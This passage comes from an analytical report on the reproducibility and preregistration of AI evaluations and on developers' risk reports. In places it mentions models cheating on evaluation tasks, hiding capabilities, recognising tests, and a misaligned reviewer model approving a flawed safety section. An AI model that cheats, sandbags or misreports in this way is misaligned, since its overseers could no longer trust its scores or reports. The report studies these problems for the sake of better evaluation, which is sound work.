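On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the UK, US and Singapore institutes' scores differed by more than 5 points. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for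 the US, which had given the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. These differences came from the test conditions rather than from an error. The institutes concluded that reporting a range of scores across prompts described the model better than any single score.

The agreement on GSM8K is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it looks, because the institutes reached it after seeing each other's results. Disagreement gives teams a reason to look for mistakes, but they would have had little reason to look if the same mistake had lowered all three scores equally.

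The most demanding comparison so far is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), in which the Singapore and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary office work. Each institute designed six scenarios. They used the same three models, scoring criteria and AI grader, but built their harnesses separately. The table gives the share of runs in which a model did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

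| Scenarios designed by | Model | Run by Singapore | Run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of scores are within 5 points of each other, though Baek and colleagues take the differences as a sign of how difficult reproducibility is. The scores on the Korean scenarios are even closer if unfinished runs count as failures. Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached its step limit, whereas Korea had none to exclude. Counting Singapore's unfinished runs would change its three scores to 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within 2 points of Korea's.

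The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, with a gap of 23 points. If the 60 runs on each side are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time in a single comparison, and about 5% of the time in at least one of six comparisons. The gap is therefore probably real. It comes almost entirely from correctness, because the model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but fully correct in only 35 of Singapore's and 21 of Korea's. Both setups found that Model B handled data safely in these scenarios, but they disagreed on how often it finished the job properly.

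Two evaluations can produce similar safety scores even if the model had fewer opportunities to fail in one of them. On the Korean scenarios, Model C met 84.6% of the applicable safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 80.2% in Korea's. But 2.5% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1% in Korea's did not apply, because the model never reached the relevant step. An agent that never sends an email, for example, cannot leak information in it, so Korea's score covers fewer opportunities to fail.

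### Agreement without correctness

Even perfect agreement can come from repeating the same mistake. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 language models acting as graders. In most tests, a grader chose the better of two answers. They repeated the comparisons to see whether the grader gave the same verdict, and swapped the order of the answers to see whether position affected it.

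When each pair of answers is shown in both orders, a grader that ignores position should choose the first answer half the time. Position bias measures how far the grader is from that rate. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but a position bias of 0.192, so it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. A team that reran either grader would have got almost the same verdicts and might have concluded that they were sound. Swapping the order reveals position bias but not self-preference, because a grader that prefers its own answers would do so in either position.

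Graders can also agree with people partly by luck. Norman and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of expert-judged comparisons, graders that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, *p*ₑ would be one third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and kappa may include them, which would account for much of the remaining gap. The evidence is stronger that one benchmark is not enough to choose a grader. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench,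 which has objectively correct answers.

Automatic tests of computer code can be consistently wrong too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even though those changes would pass again each time the tests were rerun.

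Errors in a benchmark can also make models look weaker than they are. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. The original benchmark was therefore roughly right for comparing agents, but it could have led evaluators to conclude wrongly that an agent was below a fixed level of ability. Other teams running the same tasks would have reproduced that mistake.

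### When the model or the test changes

An AI developer can withdraw a model or update it without telling users, whereas in most sciences a second team can obtain the same material years later. Norman and colleagues collected their judgements over five weeks in March and April 2026, and warn that models on company servers can change without notice, so their figures may not describe the same graders today.

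Downloadable models avoid part of this problem, since anyone can keep an exact copy. But most testers rent access from companies that run the models, and Epoch AI found that scores varied between these companies. Some companies cut answers short or had lower length limits than they advertised. When Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort through one service, the setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

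The best remedy is for developers to keep an unchanged copy of each tested model and let evaluators use it after withdrawing the model from the public. Evaluators can preserve their own tests more easily. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines several of its tests and plans to link each result to the exact version of the code that produced it.

Freezing a benchmark permanently would preserve its mistakes, so Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that show which earlier work users can keep after an update. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or the agent's environment have changed and testers must run the models again. A change in the second number affects only the marking, so testers can re-mark old attempts. A change in the third leaves old scores valid. For version 4.0, the team also gave every task an eight-hour limit, after using Anthropic's method to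 set resources high enough that they rarely affect the result.

### Secret questions and dangerous answers

Outsiders usually need a test's questions to check it, but publishing them can make the test less useful, especially now that agents with internet access may look up the solutions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public. A secret test stays useful for longer, but outsiders must trust the organisation that holds it.

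A test can also be secret from the public but known to a developer. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Held-out problems let a tester check whether a model does worse on problems its developer has never seen, but 50 is a small sample. If a model's true score is 25% on both groups, the difference between its scores on the 250 known problems and the 50 hidden ones has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. The hidden score would have to be about 13 points lower before the tester could be fairly confident that the model had benefited from exposure.

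*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that a trusted organisation run companies' private tests on models from every developer and publish only the scores. Outsiders could compare models without seeing the questions, but they could not check the quality of the questions. A second organisation would have to do that in confidence. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, want evaluators to record the exact version of a test and a hash of its questions, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing the hash would let outsiders confirm that two teams had used identical questions.

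Answers to tests of dangerous abilities need protection as well, since a transcript of a model giving correct advice on a biological weapon could help someone build one. To repeat a developer's capability test, outsiders would also need the version of the model that does not refuse requests and a secure place to use it. A government institute or specialist contractor could meet those conditions, but most academics could not, so results about the most dangerous abilities are likely to have the fewest independent checks.

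### Practical ways to check a result

Full transcripts are probably the most useful thing an evaluator can publish when the content is safe to share. The three institutes used them to find the cause of their GSM8K gap, and other teams can regrade them even after the developer has withdrawn the model. But a transcript records only what a model did on one occasion, and publishing it reveals the questions to anyone training the next model.

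Shared harnesses remove many accidental differences. Epoch AI and the Korean institute, for example, both use an open framework called Inspect. But everyone who uses a harness inherits its faults, and a standard one may suit some models better than others. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* therefore suggests that an outside organisation run each model in a standard harness, also run it in the developer's own harness if the developer wants, and report both scores. The developer would supply the model at least a week before release, though the post notes that it is hard to verify that the public later gets the same model.

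Repeating every test would be expensive, but an outside body could rerun a random sample of the results that developers submit. If a fraction *q* of the results are seriously wrong, the chance that a sample of *m* includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If 10% of the results are wrong, rerunning 29 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of including a wrong one. Developers would not know in advance which results the checker would choose, so they would have a reason to document all of them carefully.

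The checker also needs to decide how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce the result. In the example with 79 hacking tasks, two honest runs with one attempt per task could easily differ by 11 points, so a smaller error in a submitted score might go unnoticed. If both sides made ten attempts per task, the checker could detect an error of about 3.5 points.

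## Preregistration of AI evaluations

To preregister an evaluation, a team makes a time-stamped record of its hypotheses, method and planned analysis before seeing any results. Readers can later compare the record with what the team published. This can prevent a developer from trying many setups before publishing a score, or at least reveal that it did. Rerunning the test can confirm the score, but it doesn't show how many other setups the developer tried first.

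Preregistration is well established in medicine and psychology. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Many psychologists began preregistering their work after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that tests of AI agents now need preregistration too, and notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is some evidence that preregistration works, but it is not conclusive, because researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

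### What a plan fixes

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model can solve fewer than 20% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model solves fewer than 20% of tasks of this kind |
| Model | The exact version, with its reasoning and randomness settings |
| Prompts and harness | The full text of every prompt, the tools and the token limit |
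| Sample size | 200 tasks, with one attempt each |
| Exclusions | Rerun an attempt once if a tool crashes; drop a task only if its reference solution fails |
| Scoring | A program checks each answer, and two people review any suspected cheating |
| Decision rule | Make the claim only if the whole 95% interval is below 20% |

Under the usual standard-error formula, the developer could make the claim only if the model solved 30 tasks or fewer. Without the decision rule, a developer whose model solved 36 tasks might report that its 18% score was below the limit, even though the confidence interval extends to about 23%.

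Under Vaccaro's template, a team that uses the model through an API also records the API version and the date of access. If an AI model marks the answers, the team includes the grader's version and prompt in the plan. The team also states how many prompts and models it tried in pilot tests, and whether those results influenced the hypothesis.

Researchers usually file their plans with a public service such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which dates the document and lets them keep it private for a time. A developer with secret test questions could file a hash of the questions instead of the text.

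The plan also separates confirmatory results, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which suggest new hypotheses. In the example, the result for the 20% claim is confirmatory. If the team then notices that the model fails mainly on tasks involving web servers, that finding is exploratory, and the team would need new tasks to confirm it. A plan can include choices that depend on early results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the team will add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and use harder questions if it is above 90%.

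### Eleven chances of a false positive

At the usual 5% significance level, an analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. If a team runs eleven independent analyses, the chance that at least one of them finds such an effect is

1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 0.43

If there is no real effect, a team that tries 11 independent analyses, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 43% risk of getting at least one. If the team reports only the successful analysis, the risk will appear to have been 5%. Trying analyses until one gives the desired result is called p-hacking, and people can do it without realising. Analyses of the same data are usually correlated, which makes the risk lower than 43%, but it will still be above 5% unless they are all practically the same analysis.

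A reader who knows about all eleven can keep the overall risk at 5% or less by requiring each to pass at 0.05/11, or about 0.45%. The reader cannot do this if the team reports only one.

Researchers can run the same AI experiment in many different ways. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent, human-like anchoring. The range probably overstates the freedom a researcher would have in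 practice, because each result comes from a single question and averaging over all five would narrow it.

### The 2023 proposal for predictive models

Machine-learning researchers already guard against one form of this problem by setting aside some test data until the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argued that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose the prediction task that makes their model look best. They cite work on predicting how often people will repost a social media message. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation.

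One proposed preregistration plan has two parts. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. After training but before the final test, they record the details of the finished model, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already looked at the test data. This lets them improve the model freely without changing what counts as success.

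Six doctoral students tried preregistration in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Five saw benefits, and several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one if they had not had to commit to one. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing final score, three described going back to the test data, and two of those three thought they should be able to keep revising the plan. The trial was too small to show that preregistration makes results more accurate, but it suggests that people can fill in the form without understanding why it matters.

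### Waiting for the next model

Researchers who study people cannot collect data before recruiting participants, but a language model is available at any time, so a team can run the whole experiment, keep the setup that worked and then "preregister" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on existing models, register the full plan with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because nobody outside the developer can use that model when the plan is registered, researchers cannot adjust the method to suit it.

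To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which they knew there was no effect. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when public language models were not yet widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer.

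The team used eleven configurations, including neutral prompts, prompts that hinted at the desired answer, different randomness settings and batches of ten items. It counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The team first ran all eleven on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It registered the plan with AsPredicted on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and the team then tested five more as a follow-up.

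| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks, all models | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Hacks of the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, failed on Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

In the confirmatory test, six of seven hacks failed. This agrees with the earlier results but adds little to them, because there were only seven cases and all of them involved the same two models.

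The food-diary result could also easily be luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads, enough to pass the threshold, about 31% of the time. Statistical significance would have required 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached. Thomas and colleagues say they chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts. Across all the models, 24% of the valid results were above the threshold. If the hacks had worked purely by luck, about 24% of them should have worked again on the next model, and 27% did.

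The peer reviews are more informative. Only 12% of all valid results there crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks worked on the next model, so some of them probably exploited a weakness that several models share. For example, judging ten reviews at a time led Claude Opus 4.6 to label 3% of them as AI-written and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label 13%. Waiting for a new model therefore protects well against lucky results but less well against real biases in the method.

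The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers simulated someone who deliberately chose the most promising configuration. It detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did. Its drawback is the wait for the next release, a median of about ten days. Waiting without a commitment would not help much, because at least one of the eleven configurations still worked on four of the six new models.

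Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for research that uses a model as a measuring instrument, such as an AI grader. A developer making a claim about a particular model cannot test a different one, but it can register its plan before it finishes training the model. Waiting until the release date is too late for an internal evaluation, since staff may have used the model for weeks by then.

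### Changing the plan

Preregistration allows changes as long as readers can see them. Thomas and colleagues made one. Their registration listed the existing models they had tested, but not GPT-5.4, which was released on March 5. They added it later, disclosed this in a footnote and wrote that it did not affect the confirmatory analysis. But the seven hacks in that analysis are those of GPT-5.4, the last model released before registration. Without it, the comparison would have started from GPT-5.3, whose five hacks all failed on Grok 4.20. The change made the result slightly worse, since six out of seven hacks failed instead of five out of five, and there is no sign that it was self-serving. Readers can check this because the researchers disclosed the change and published every result.

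Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published the plan for *Qistas*, a test of whether language models treat people from Iraq's regions and religious communities equally, before testing any model. The plan contains four confirmatory hypotheses and lists research questions that the study will treat only descriptively. Before the first run, the researchers will add a dated record of the models they will test and a hash of the test questions. They will log any later deviation as a public amendment.

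Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated in advance how large a difference their test could detect. One part tests whether a model refuses one group more often, using 50 pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention. If the model treats the two requests differently in 15 pairs, the test will reliably detect a bias only if about 84% of those pairs go against the same group. Because the test could miss a smaller but still serious difference, they will report this limit with any null result. Developers who want to rule out a dangerous capability could also report how large an effect their tests could detect.

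### Four objections

Vaccaro argues that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because they let researchers try hundreds of versions of an experiment that nobody else will see. This was a response to some economists who use language models in place of human participants and think preregistration is pointless when an experiment takes thirty seconds and costs a dollar. The danger is real, but when experiments are cheap, researchers can also address it by running every reasonable version and publishing all the results. Somebody still has to decide which versions are reasonable, preferably before seeing the results. The economists' objection also doesn't apply to many safety tests, which can take 100 million tokens per attempt or weeks of expert time.

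Cheating is harder to rule out. A team can try many versions of an evaluation, register the one that worked and claim to be starting afresh. Vaccaro's template requires the team to disclose its pilot tests and confirm that it has not yet collected data, but this relies on the team's honesty. Registering a plan and then testing it on a model that has not yet been released gives stronger protection, though a team could privately register eleven plans and publish the one that succeeded, which would bring back the 43% risk. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and OSF makes plans public after a set period. These measures make cheating harder, and a false statement on a dated record does more damage to the team if someone discovers it.

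Others worry that preregistration favours tests of statistical significance over estimates and predictions. Vaccaro's answer is convincing, because a team can just as easily preregister a measure, a margin of error or a cut-off score. Thomas and colleagues used fixed cut-offs instead of significance tests. Most decisions about AI safety need an estimate, since a developer has to know how capable a model is, not just whether it performs better than chance.

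The last objection is that strict plans discourage discovery. Researchers have learned many important facts about AI models by surprise, such as how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. METR could follow its standard rule for handling cheating and still report the results under two others. Vaccaro likewise wants researchers to report surprises and label them as exploratory. That protects discovery in principle, but writing a detailed plan takes time, and a team with three days to test a model may have to choose between planning and exploring. It would make sense to preregister the few analyses that a release decision depends on and leave the rest open.

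### Thresholds as a partial plan

A capability threshold is somewhat like a preregistered decision rule, since a developer publishes it before knowing how future models will perform. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes several dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company plans for each. For instance, if a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. But the policy does not fix the tests, elicitation methods, sample size or score that would show a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will rely on.

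Anthropic's policy was once closer to a full preregistration. Until October 2024, it specified evaluations in advance, including details such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy also set out required safeguards for each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the specified tests because they might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

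These are good reasons not to fix tests for years, but a developer can publish a rule for each new test before running it. Anthropic's 2025 limit for its research tasks was a useful rule of this kind because readers could see for themselves when Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both thresholds among the policy changes since the previous risk report.

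The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, before its revision, the weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, not only AI that could replace scarce experts. According to the article, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same models may therefore have crossed the old one.

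Anthropic said that it changed the threshold to match the danger more closely. This is plausible, because "significantly help" is vague and could eventually apply to almost any capable model. Anthropic was also open about the change. Its policy requires it to publish every revision by the day it takes effect, and its website provides marked-up comparisons with earlier versions. But by May the company knew a good deal about how its models performed in biology. A finding that they are below the revised threshold is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the threshold had been fixed before anyone tested them.

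Uncertainty remained after the July revision of the research threshold, since METR still found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

When a developer revises a threshold, it could assess all its existing models against both the old and new versions, and apply only the new version to later models. Readers would then know whether the revision had changed any conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires a record of the changes but does not require assessment against both versions.

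### What preregistration cannot repair

Preregistration can commit a team to a bad test. Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers can preregister a measure that is a poor indicator of success in real use, or data that do not represent the people a model will serve. Alseelawi and Aljumaily avoided the first of these problems only by reviewing their questions before finalizing them. Of 25 groups of draft questions, 24 failed at least one check, and in some cases the prompt revealed what the test would reward.

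Elicitation is difficult to preregister because a team that fixes its prompts in advance cannot correct weaknesses it finds later. Limiting how many setups a team may try makes sense when it claims that a model has an ability, but a claim that rules out an ability becomes more convincing with more attempts. The plan for a rule-out claim should therefore set a minimum effort, for example ten different setups, and base the conclusion on the best result. That result may be slightly too high by luck, but this errs on the side of caution.

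Unreported pilot runs can make even an honest confirmatory test misleading. Suppose a developer tries five prompts, and the model's true success rates with them are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If the developer registers the first prompt and tests it on new tasks, the model will again solve about 10% of them. Using new tasks corrects for luck in the pilot scores, but not for the choice of a weak prompt. To find out that the model could do three times as well, outsiders would need the records of the pilot runs or time to try their own prompts.

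Teams can also register a test and never publish the result. Some journals address this with registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the outcome. Workshops at NeurIPS tried this for machine learning in 2020 and 2021. AI developers have no such reviewers, but they could publish each plan on the day they register it, so that a missing result would be obvious.

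## Structured self-assessment and its review

Even a preregistered test is hard to check if the developer does not explain what it did and how it drew conclusions from the results. In a structured self-assessment, a developer evaluates its own model but follows a fixed list of claims, evidence and disclosures so that others can examine each part. The developer may fill in a reporting checklist or set out its reasoning as numbered claims, which a reviewer can accept or reject one at a time.

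Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an early version of this approach in 2020, a framework for internal audits. A company's own auditors examine an AI system before release in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, so the company has a record of why it made each decision. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compared this framework with 24 other works on evaluation. It found that the framework strongly recommends reporting the auditors, scope, methods, assumptions and limitations, but does not mention how a company selects or pays auditors. The omission is natural in a framework for employees, but outside readers need this information to judge a company's conclusions about itself.

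### A checklist for the test

STREAM, a standard published in 2025, is a checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 items in six categories.

| Category | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, how people or a model marked them, and checks on the marking |
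| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompting and tools |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed to interpret the results, and any disagreements |

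*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and all three researchers then met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. At most 23 items apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking.

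OpenAI's report on o3 at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 satisfied at most 11 of 23 items for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. A report that matched the best performance on each item would have at least partially satisfied 16 of 23, eight of them fully, so each company could have improved its report considerably by adopting practices from its competitors' reports.

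For example, all three companies used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reported human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts answered a harder version, but it still suggests that the model is much more capable than Google DeepMind's own comparison with earlier Gemini models indicated.

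None of the reports satisfied the remaining seven items. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have falsified its conclusion. The last two are especially important for a rule-out claim. Stein-Perlman had criticised the same companies on both points without using a checklist.

All three reports predate STREAM, so the scores reflect what companies chose to disclose rather than how well they follow the standard. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies had published too little for a useful comparison. Reporting has since improved in at least one respect, because OpenAI published thresholds for its Critical-level biology tests of GPT-6 Astra.

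### A checklist for the tester

STREAM covers how a developer ran a test, but a reader also needs to know who ran it and under what conditions. Staufer and colleagues proposed reporting this in an "audit card", which can be a separate document or part of a system card. The card covers six kinds of context, and evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

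To see how much of this evaluators already reported, the researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for nothing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Context | What an audit card should give | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, the purpose of the test, and when the results will go out of date | 1.25 |
| Method | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
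| Review | Independent checks, a contact for corrections, and clear definitions | 1.10 |
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | The type of access, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected and paid the auditors | 0.15 |

Evaluators usually described what they had tested but rarely said who had paid them or what access they had, which readers need to know to judge their independence. Only three of the 20 reports contained any information about integrity, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports from the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI all scored zero on this criterion.

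Across all the categories, those seven reports averaged about 1.0, and the 13 from developers averaged about 0.8. The gap is much narrower than in the study of social-impact reporting, where third parties scored more than three times as high as developers. Practices also varied within companies, with Google DeepMind's four reports ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

Like the scores for social-impact reporting, these scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report that openly stated that nobody had reviewed its methods, and explained why, would get full marks for review. This is reasonable for a disclosure standard, because the reader learns about the weakness, but it makes the total unsuitable as a grade for the evaluation.

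### Dividing a conclusion into claims

A complete checklist doesn't explain why the results support the conclusion. For that, a developer has to write out its argument, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. The longest-developed part concerns misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic focused on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and divided its argument into eight claims:

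1. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
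6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, general misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model is low.

The division helps a critic locate a disagreement. Someone who thinks Anthropic's monitoring is poor can dispute claims 5 and 6 while accepting claim 3. The critic can then work out how much the dispute matters, because claims 3 and 6 multiply. General misalignment can cause a catastrophe only if it exists and the safeguards fail.

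Anthropic supports claim 3 with four subclaims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Two of the four support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can together justify "very unlikely", but only if they are sufficiently independent. In general,

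odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where each *L* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the model is misaligned, divided by its probability if the model is not.

Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of misalignment at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and each of the other three pieces of evidence is a third as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is not. If the three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, or a chance of about 0.9%. If they share the same blind spot and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If the safeguards fail 40% of the time when the model is misaligned, the chance of both misalignment and safeguard failure is about 0.4% in the first case and 3% in the second. These numbers are only an illustration, but the difference between the two cases is why a reviewer should check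 whether the subclaims depend on the same assumptions, as well as checking each one.

Anthropic lists four limitations that could make the argument fail. The models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and might recognise tests more often than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Context-dependent misalignment might also take forms that are more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

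Numbered claims are still difficult to test when they use phrases such as "somewhat likely", which different readers may take to mean anything from 55% to 80%. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify. The August report partly answers this complaint because its claims are structured, but they are not standardised, and another company could divide the same risk differently. Cotra's deeper objection, which a better layout cannot resolve, is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.

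The final rating also involved a judgement outside the argument. Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Because Anthropic had written down the argument, readers can see that the rating does not follow from the claims alone, and can ask what the incidents added.

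### A review by the model

Anthropic also published Claude Mythos 5's review of the misalignment section, which assesses that model among others. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model began by stating its conflict of interest and described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record.

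The review also made three criticisms. It judged part of the section more reassuring than the full record supported. It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published a summary. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

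A review like this can find omissions that an outsider would miss. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the same section for METR, could not search the company's messages for evidence that contradicted it. A model can read many messages in minutes, and people at the company can then check what it finds.

Mythos 5's criticisms are much more useful than its approval. Anthropic staff can check the records to confirm whether a mechanism failed, whatever the model's motives. But if Mythos 5 were misaligned and able to hide it, it would have a reason to call the section faithful, so its approval is weak evidence on the main question. Even an honest model might share the blind spots of the people who trained it. The review is also entirely internal, since Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question, what the reviewer could access and what to publish.

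Anthropic could measure how thorough the model is by planting errors in a draft. Suppose staff remove ten important facts and the model notices eight of the omissions. If it also finds four genuine omissions, the draft probably has about five genuine omissions in all, because 4/0.8 = 5. The estimate assumes that the planted omissions are as hard to find as the real ones. A model from another developer could repeat the exercise, which would address the conflict of interest but require giving a competitor's model access to Anthropic's internal records.

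### How METR reviews a risk argument

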